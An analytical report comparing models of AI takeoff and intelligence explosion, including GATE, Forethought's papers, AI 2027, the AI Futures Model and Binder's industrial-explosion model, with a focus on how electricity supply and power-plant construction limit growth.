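Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE, and neither mentioned the supply of electricity. In one, the economist Ben Golub praised the paper for including physical limits and bottlenecks, which he thought technology leaders often ignored. He called some assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of the formulas.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was too conservative. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He doubted that GATE accounted for AI that is faster or more capable than people, and asked whether such AI could greatly speed up the construction of chip factories. The same question applies to power stations. GATE's adjustment timescale stays the same throughout a simulation, so AI never speeds up construction in the model.

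Epoch AI also released an interactive version with more than forty parameters, including the ceiling, adjustment costs and the fixed resource. Epoch AI warned that some settings cause optimisation errors, and suggested making small changes to check whether a surprising result is real. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the optional additions can make the simulation especially unstable. One of Greenblatt's simulations never finished.

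Epoch AI's current documentation gives no results for a lower ceiling, steeper adjustment costs or an active fixed resource. From its experience with the model, Epoch AI considers the most important parameters to be the amount of training needed for full automation, the FLOP gap and the returns to research. It plans to test all the parameters systematically but has not yet done so. The equations show that the ceiling can't matter much at its default setting, but without such a test it is hard to know how long steeper adjustment costs would delay automation.

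### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes a similar calculation without an economic model. It estimates how much effective compute could grow through better software, better chips and more chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the paper as a rough research note.

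To estimate how much software could improve, Forethought compared AI training with human learning. It expected a future model, GPT-6, to need about 10²⁹ FLOP of training, which is 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) what a person's brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Better data and algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

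For chips, GATE used Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a conventional computer needs to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Assuming ten erasures per FLOP, chips could reach 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, more than 6 orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure for today. Current chip technology could achieve only about 2 of those orders of magnitude.

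Energy limits the number of chips. AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and according to Forethought, this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or about 5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

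GATE's default limits can be put in the same terms, starting from the roughly 10 GW that AI used worldwide in 2025 and the efficiency of an H100:

| Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | GATE | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 | 12 |
| FLOP per joule | 3.5 | 6 |
| Energy for AI, on Earth | 5 | 5 |
| Total | about 13 | about 23 |

GATE and Forethought's estimates are similar on energy and differ almost entirely on technology. Even if AI's energy supply never grew, Forethought's estimates would leave room for 18 orders of magnitude of progress, compared with 7 or 8 in GATE. Software is the most uncertain part, and Epoch AI's documentation gives it a plausible range of 2 to 12 orders of magnitude.

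Neither calculation estimates how long it would take to build the energy supply. Forethought set aside human constraints such as regulation, and noted that progress could slow long before reaching a physical limit. Even if the energy available to AI doubled every year, a 300,000-fold increase would take about 18 years.

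## Models that take the supply of computing as given

Another group of models estimates how fast AI could improve through better software alone. Some hold the supply of physical computing fixed, and others use an outside forecast of it. Better AI does not increase the supply of chips or electricity in these models, so energy can affect the results only through the assumed supply of computing.

### What a given supply assumes about power

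These models hold computing fixed, which is a stricter limit than a power cap. Under a cap, more efficient chips still raise physical computing by about 40% a year, whereas these models allow neither new power nor better chips. After two years of normal efficiency gains, the same amount of computing would need only about half the electricity. Adding a power cap to such a model therefore changes nothing unless the cap is too low to run the chips that already exist.

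A model that uses an outside forecast of computing also includes an assumption about power, because computing takes electricity. If the forecaster allowed for power shortages, the forecast already reflects them, and a modeller who adds a separate power limit counts the same shortages twice. If the forecaster didn't, the model includes the assumption that there will be enough power.

### When software progress feeds on itself

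Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model AI that can do research as well as people can. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the core of the argument in two equations. The first is for research labour:

L = C × A

C is the computing available for research and A is the efficiency of the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The second is a semi-endogenous growth equation, like those in Davidson's 2023 model:

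rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

δ is a constant. λ is at most one, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Replacing L with C × A gives

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The explosion condition is that λ is greater than β. The exponent on A is then greater than one, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. The condition means that progress keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

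Davidson's 2023 estimate for software, an r of 1.25, corresponds to a β of 0.8. If researchers duplicate no work, λ is 1 and the exponent is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.7, the exponent is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7% longer, so a moderate change in how well researchers work in parallel determines whether there is an explosion.

In this form of the model, only software efficiency accumulates. The model includes no stock of energy or power stations. Forethought holds C constant because it assumes that software would improve much faster than the supply of computing could grow. C affects the pace of improvement but isn't part of the explosion condition. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.8 and software is improving fast enough to double every three months when AI takes over the research. In the equation, software efficiency becomes infinite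 after 1.8 years. With half as much computing, this takes 3.6 years.

A power shortage could therefore delay a software explosion but never prevent one. That conclusion depends on computing being used only to run AI researchers. In practice, researchers also need computing for experiments.

### Experiments and the 32-fold ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this second use with a standard formula for production from two inputs:

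Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The coefficients of ½ give the two inputs equal weight. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below one, so fixed computing limits the pace of progress however much research labour grows.

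Take a ρ of −0.2, which is an elasticity of 0.83, and keep K at 1. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the computing term:

Y = (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

Unlimited AI researchers, however clever, could make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The formula gives these speeds for other values of ρ:

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
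|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

With ten times today's labour, the choice of ρ makes little difference unless ρ is far below zero. Forethought claims that the choice also matters little with up to 1,000 times today's labour, if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. That understates the difference, since at 1,000 times the speeds vary by a factor of three across that range.

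The ceiling is proportional to K, so it rises and falls with the power available for computing. Computing also matters more as labour becomes abundant. At a ρ of −0.2, halving the computing for experiments would slow progress by 30% today, but by 43% once labour had grown 1,000-fold. The AI researchers also run on chips, so a power shortage could reduce L as well as K. Halving both would halve the pace of progress, whatever the value of ρ.

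### How high the ceiling might be

The argument for a low ceiling relies on estimates from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a software explosion would therefore end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that this value would limit progress to about six times today's speed. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

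Once AI had made the best possible use of a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow from its maximum speed, because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

Forethought thinks that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to a software explosion. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

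Longer-run studies find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent methods that make better use of them. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days or weeks. In an extreme example, which it credits to Greenblatt, unlimited AIs could replace the computer running an experiment by doing the arithmetic in their heads. This works only if the AIs' labour requires no computing power or electricity. In fact they run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would use far more electricity than running the experiment on a computer.

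A more practical argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same chips and power. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that a fixed stock of computing allows a fixed number of those. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest runs grew faster than total computing. This is good evidence against that version of the objection, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed computing, because total computing grew quickly throughout those ten years.

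Forethought also estimates ρ by working backwards from the maximum speed each value implies. It finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. It concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the judgement about maximum speed rests on conversations with AI researchers, none of whom has seen research with unlimited labour. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

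The paper estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, defined as growth in effective training compute of at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year, without more hardware. Power supply makes little direct difference to that total, because physical computing grows in a year by only 0.15 orders of magnitude from efficiency gains alone, or by 0.7 at the recent trend for training runs. In the other 60–90% of cases, software alone doesn't produce that much growth within a year, and the growth of physical computing matters much more.

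### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations above treat feedback as continuous, so any gain in software immediately produces more research. In practice, developers train a model, use it to design a better one and then train that. Forethought calls the length of one such round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can go to infinity.

If every round of improvement takes six months, growth can be faster than exponential, because each round can multiply capability by more than the last. But capability stays finite at every date, since only a finite number of finite improvements have been made by then. It can become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, gave an example in 1985. If computers double in speed after two years, and AI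 researchers running on them then need half as long for the next doubling, the rounds take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, which add up to four years. If the rounds instead take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, their sum grows without limit, and capability stays finite at every date.

Forethought thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The shortest loops take seconds, as when AI rewrites its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. But these loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and would soon run out of improvements. Better methods of pretraining, the main stage of training, take months to yield results. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades. Forethought's suggested path therefore begins with exponential growth at the speed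 of human research, accelerates as AI takes over, settles into a faster exponential once generation times can't get any shorter, and later levels off.

Takeoff could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a decade of progress would take a year.

In physical supply, rounds tend to get longer as developers spend more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait at each level of investment:

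| Step | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

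In an 18-month takeoff, a developer that trains a new AI model every six months completes three rounds of training, while a large power plant ordered on the first day would still be under construction at the end. A takeoff model can therefore reasonably leave out AI's effect on the supply of computing over 18 months, but not over ten years. In that time, the cycle in which AI helps expand the supply of computing and the added computing improves AI could repeat several times, and AI might also learn to build faster.

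### AI 2027: power as a check on chips

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a takeoff in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much computing the scenario's companies would have. He expected the world's stock of computing to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

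Chip supply sets the growth in computing. Dean expected advanced packaging and fast memory to let chip production grow by 65% a year, while chips of a given size became 35% faster each year. Together these would raise the stock of computing about 2.25-fold a year. After 2027, the supply of silicon wafers would become the limit and slow production growth to about 25% a year.

Dean calculated the power only afterwards, by multiplying the number of chips by what each would draw. AI would need 62 GW worldwide at the end of 2027, including about 50 GW in the United States. The leading company alone would use about 10 GW. The American figure would be about 3.5% of the country's total generating capacity, which he expected to be 1,350 GW.

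AI's added demand is better compared with added generating capacity than with total capacity, because other customers already use most of the existing electricity. If the United States had the same share of AI power in 2024 as in the 2027 forecast, American AI would need about 43 GW more by the end of 2027. Dean expected the country's total generating capacity to grow by about 70 GW from early 2025. AI would need roughly 60% of that growth, and more in practice because part of the new capacity is solar and wind.

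The forecast for power per chip also looks low. Dean assumed that an H100 in a data centre needs 1,000 watts, compared with Epoch AI's 1,700. He forecast 15 GW of AI power worldwide at the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's later count of chips implies about 30 GW. The difference in power per chip could account for most of that gap. Raising Dean's total for 2027 by the same factor of 1.7 gives about 105 GW. His forecast of computing would not change, because no equation in his model makes the number of chips depend on power.

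The check gives a better result for the leading company, because Dean's 10 GW is close to what OpenAI itself planned. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI notes that reaching 12 GW by the end of 2027 would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold annual growth between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's plan doesn't show that the power will be available, however.

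The scenario's AI researchers need little of that power. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing and use another 35% for experiments. If power divides the same way, the researchers need 0.6 GW and their experiments 3.5 GW. A developer short of electricity could keep all its researchers running and cut the experiments, which would lower K in Forethought's formula and leave L unchanged.

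The lack of a link between power and chips matters more over longer periods. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, calculates that his forecast implied 435 GW of AI power by 2030, nearly as much as the United States generates on average. It reports that the AI Futures Project now expects slower growth, mainly because of limits on lithography machines rather than electricity.

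### When software progress depends on computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses an outside forecast, OpenAI's projection of its own spending on computing, but assumes there will be no software explosion. It predicts AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In this model, progress in algorithms depends on growth in computing, so a slowdown in computing slows software progress too. If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

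Under that assumption, a power cap would greatly slow progress. If it cut the growth of computing from fivefold a year to the 1.4-fold that efficiency gains allow, growth measured in orders of magnitude would fall to about a fifth of its former rate. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every 19 months.

The evidence for the model supports only part of this. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with about the same slope in both. This shows what more computing does for a given set of algorithms, but not that researchers would find better algorithms more slowly if computing stopped growing, which is the assumption that gives a power cap such a large effect.

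### The AI Futures Model: energy as a reason for slower growth

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, simulates three stages. AI first automates all of a company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In most simulations, more than half of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software.

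The AI Futures Project's explanation of the model's inputs lists energy with chip production, investment and recruitment among the limits that could soon slow the growth of AI's inputs. The simulation takes yearly figures for the leading company's computing and has no separate variable for electricity, so a user who expects a power shortage has to lower those figures by hand.

The median forecast for full automation of coding was about five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. Assuming slower growth in computing and in the number of human researchers accounted for about one of those years. Counting the computing that experiments need, which the earlier model had left out, accounted for another.

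How computing affects the takeoff itself depends on research taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in taste alone, with no extra computing and no further help from coding, would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each takes at most about 70% as long as the previous one.

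If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months when each is 30% shorter than the last, and six and a half years when each is 20% longer. A developer whose doublings were getting shorter would hardly notice a power shortage. When doublings get longer, more computing is the main way to speed things up, and in some simulations the explosion stalls until more computing becomes available.

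The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, used his own judgement to adjust for this. He raised his probability of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because automating hardware and the economy could provide more computing when research taste alone isn't enough. He raised the probability for under one year only from 26% to 30%. The larger change at three years is consistent with the time needed to expand physical supply, but his adjustment includes no equation for how fast anyone could build power plants.

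In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added methods for predicting when coding will be automated, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI already speeds up research, and its forecasts moved slightly earlier. On 10 November it published its Q3.5 Timelines Update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

On that schedule, the power supply for the start of the takeoff is largely settled. Based on Epoch AI's lead times, a data centre begun in the month of the update would open between late 2027 and late 2028, and a large power plant begun at the same time would open a year after the data centre.

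## Binder's input-output model: energy as something the economy must build

Damon Binder's 2026 series, *The AI industrial explosion*, presents the first takeoff model in this report with an equation for how fast an economy could build power plants. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. In his model, a power station is a product like any other. Building one takes steel, concrete, machinery and energy, and the existing energy industry has to supply that energy.

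Binder assumes from the start that AI can do any human job. Unlike the software models, his does not predict when such AI will arrive or how quickly it will improve. He measures growth in physical output because GDP depends on prices, which would change radically if machines made everything.

### What industries buy from one another

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The US government still surveys businesses for tables of this kind every five years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that the latest tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds.

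Leaving out foreign trade, an industry's output has four possible uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

If people consume nothing, whatever remains after the first two uses becomes new capital. Binder looks for the fastest rate, g, at which all industries can then expand together:

x = A·x + D·x + g × B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the inputs the industry uses up, D gives the capital that wears out in a year, and B gives the capital the industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible value of g, the growth rate.

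With a single industry the calculation is short. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 5 cents of capital and requires 75 cents of capital in total. That leaves 45 cents to invest, so

g = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year

Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, or about 14 months.

Binder gets almost the same answer from the real American tables. If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 a year. If factories ran day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, it would be 0.85. Including the cost of robots and computers lowers the 0.85 to 0.79, a doubling time of under 11 months. If they cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the rate falls to 0.46.

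The present economy grows far more slowly than the maximum rate because new factories would have no workers. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. An economy growing at the maximum rate would consist largely of heavy industry. In *The AI industrial explosion*, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

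Data centres make up only 0.5% of that output, and they need little electricity. Binder estimates that one eight-chip server, drawing about 12 kilowatts, can replace 130 workers. Replacing the whole American workforce would take about 15 GW, compared with 280 GW if each worker's replacement had its own H100. Most of the difference comes from assuming that a server runs all week, covering the hours of more than four people, and that each chip provides nearly four times as much computing, partly through 8-bit arithmetic. The main users of energy in this model are mines, smelters and factories, whereas in earlier models energy was scarce because chips needed it.

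### Energy payback time as a bound on growth

Binder calculates a payback time for every industry, which is how long the industry's capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself. That output includes what other industries use up in making the replacement. For electricity, it includes the power used to smelt the steel for a power station and to make the machines that mined the ore.

The bound g ≤ 1 ÷ τ applies to every industry, where τ is its payback time. For energy, the growth rate has to be below this bound, because the rest of the growing economy needs energy too.

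Binder compared two versions of an automated American economy. Both run their factories at the emergency rate and do without offices and other capital that only serves human workers. One keeps today's energy mix. The other replaces fossil fuels with electricity and generates all of it with present-day solar panels.

| Industry | Payback time, today's mix | Payback time, electrified with solar |
|---|---|---|
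| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Energy has the longest payback time in both versions, but it limits growth much more in the solar one. With today's mix, oil and gas alone would allow a growth rate of 9 per year, so they are far from being the binding constraint by themselves. Growth is slower than that because every industry needs the products of many others. In the solar economy, electricity alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy can grow at 0.48.

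Binder also calculated what would happen if energy cost nothing:

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 1.15 | about 7 months |
| Electrified with solar | 0.48 | about 17 months |
| Free | about 1.5 | under 6 months |

Free energy would make the fossil-fuelled economy grow only about 30% faster, because that economy would still have to build machine tools and steel mills. The solar economy would grow three times as fast. The inverse of the growth rate is a rough estimate of how long the economy takes to reproduce itself. This is 0.87 years with today's energy mix, 2.1 years with solar and 0.67 years with free energy. By that measure, energy accounts for about a quarter of the time with today's mix and two thirds with solar.

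### Fossil fuels allow faster growth until they run out

The world has already used about half of its recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil burned in the meantime. At that rate, the oil would run out when the capital stock was 2.5 to 3 times its present size. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in about 18 months. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

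Oil would also become expensive before it ran out. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first few doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times, but the extra capital for all these metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

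To see what replacing fossil fuels would cost, Binder rebuilt the whole electricity supply from one technology at a time. Electric motors need about a third of the energy that engines do, so electrifying everything raises electricity demand by only 42%. The results depend on which year's actual or projected costs he used:

| Year of costs | Solar, no storage | Solar with 4 hours of batteries | Wind | Nuclear |
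|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2030 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2035 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Every option is slower than the fossil-fuelled economy's 0.79. Nuclear power is only slightly ahead of solar with batteries at 2030 costs, though its advantage is probably larger than the table shows, since four hours of storage won't last through a night. Binder concludes that at today's costs, an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

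The solar figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.48 in his later comparison. That economy had a faster starting point, 1.15 instead of 0.79, yet it grows more slowly than the 0.61 given here for solar at 2023 costs. Growth is slower with solar than with fossil fuels in both cases, but how much slower evidently depends on how one estimates the panels' cost.

### Construction delays

All these rates assume that capital becomes useful as soon as someone makes it. Binder shows the effect of a delay with an economy that has only one industry:

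g = k × e^(−g × L)

Here k is the growth rate without delays, and L is the average time between making a piece of capital and putting it to use. g is close to k when L is short, but better technology adds little to g when L is long. With a one-year delay, making capital ten times as productive raises k from 1 to 10 but g only from 0.57 to 1.75.

For the full set of industries, *The AI industrial explosion* uses separate delays for structures and equipment. A delay of six months for structures and about a month for equipment lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66. A delay of two years for structures and six months for equipment lowers it to 0.46. These delays are average waits for each piece of capital. They are roughly half the construction time because builders add materials gradually, so a six-month delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai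 factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

When Binder combined the shorter delays with a doubling of the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, he got a growth rate of 0.59 a year, which doubles the economy in 14 months. His estimate of how fast the economy without offices could grow falls from 1.15 to 0.88 a year once he includes the shortest delays he considers achievable.

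### The first doubling takes the longest

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow that fast. Binder therefore modelled the transition from the 2017 economy, with its industries grouped into 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides each year how much capacity to use and what to build, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

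In Binder's model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Their present output is small compared with what rapid growth requires, so the planner can quickly direct a lot of investment into them. Utilities, mostly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors to grow because they already make up a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. With factories running day and night and no construction delays, utility output takes 2.4 years to double. Realistic delays lengthen that to about four years, and Binder expects the next doubling to take another two.

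A doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. Epoch AI's argument that the United States could supply 100 GW for AI required growth of only 2 to 3% a year. Binder's planner can achieve much faster growth because robots supply unlimited labour and nearly everything the economy doesn't consume goes into expansion.

The planner gains little from scrapping existing buildings and machines to reuse their parts, because most are in use and houses don't help make factories. Even if the planner could recover nearly all their value, utilities would double only a few months sooner. Saving more also stops helping above about 70% of output, because the limit is then how fast the machinery and construction industries can grow. With a savings rate of 30% and a delay of one year, utilities take nearly seven years to double.

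For the first few years after full automation, energy in Binder's model grows much more slowly than the model's headline rate of one doubling a year. A takeoff that lasted 18 months would end before electricity supply had doubled.

### Production methods for an economy without workers

Binder next let production methods change. Businesses chose today's methods when labour was expensive, so these methods use a lot of machinery to save labour. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people but tied up less capital for each tonne of steel. If robots could staff it, the old mill would be the better one to copy. Cheap, short-lived equipment also becomes more attractive, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine lasting 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of the machine's life. Binder estimates that methods already in use, now or in the past, would allow a growth rate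 of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Binder then applied the same reasoning to the power system, this time allowing new technology. Present-day silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Most of their weight helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. Such durability has little value in an economy that doubles every few months, so he designed a system to last one year and take as little energy as possible to build.

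The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, convert sunlight into electricity, and each is only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Binder expects the film to convert 25% of the light that reaches it. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, allowing for night, dust and heat. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make, which it would generate in about 28 hours.

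The rest of the system costs more energy than the film. Each watt delivered over 1,000 km, with storage for the night, requires:

| Component | Energy to build, megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 |
| Storage | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

At one watt, repaying 0.90 megajoules takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. About half of that energy goes into the 1,000 km transmission line, mainly for its aluminium conductors and steel towers. If the power were used where the panels stand, the payback time would be 4.3 days.

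Binder chose to store electricity in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion. But lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored, and iron ore costs almost nothing to obtain.

Better chemistry could shorten the payback time further, but thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making any material from what is found in nature. If every process reached that minimum, the payback time of the 1,000 km system would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. The best iron and aluminium plants are already within about a factor of two of their minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that.

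### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every week if the factories that build it took no energy to construct. But they do take energy, and the faster the economy grows, the more they add to the energy needed for each panel.

The aluminium smelting cell shows why. It takes about 2,600 gigajoules to build and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which take about 62,000 gigajoules to make. After 16 days, making its aluminium has taken as much energy as building the cell did. Binder calls this the breakeven time. Spread over a full year of production, the energy used to build the cell adds only 4% to the energy needed to make the metal. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average age of a machine is 1/g. If that is 19 days, the energy used to build the cell has to be spread over 19 days of production, and it adds more than 80%.

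Binder made this calculation for 36 processes. For each, he multiplied the days it contributes to the payback time by its breakeven time. Aluminium smelting contributes about 3 days and has a breakeven time of 16, which gives 46 after rounding. The factories that make transmission towers add 29 and those that make silicon switches 17. The sum over all processes is 154, so the full payback time, with factories included, is

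τ = 10.4 + 154 × g

If all the energy goes into expansion, g × τ equals one:

154 × g² + 10.4 × g = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. At that growth rate, the full payback time is 18.7 days, of which the factories account for 8.3.

Binder then added delays. Processing the materials takes only a few days on average, though copper needs a week of refining and a solar field can't start work until sunrise. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest ones up to five, because their linings crack if they warm up too fast. With these delays the doubling time rises to 16 days. The results for his four designs are:

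| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Storage makes the long-distance system faster. Without it, the line has to carry the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

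No one has built the factories in Binder's model. He developed the design with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had Claude size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. He checked them against the government tables and found that most are one to six times lighter, relative to what they produce, than their counterparts today. When he used the capital requirements of today's industries instead, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32. This makes the general result more credible than the exact figures, because the system would still double in weeks even if the factories were much heavier than he assumes.

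A power system that doubles every 16 days sets only an upper bound on the economy's growth rate, and the true limit could be much lower. Binder thinks mines and smelters could probably keep up, but vehicles, robots and chips might not, since they depend on longer supply chains and more complicated manufacturing. He has no comparable estimate for these three.

### Materials

At a scale of 18 terawatts, about what the world uses now, the film would cover roughly 680,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Texas. Some materials would run short well before the land did:

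| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Iodine and caesium reserves would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder thinks other perovskites could do without caesium. Tin and nickel reserves would last until about 500 terawatts. Doubling every 16 days, an 18-terawatt system would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks, and the 1,600 terawatts that GATE's ceiling allows for computing in under four months.

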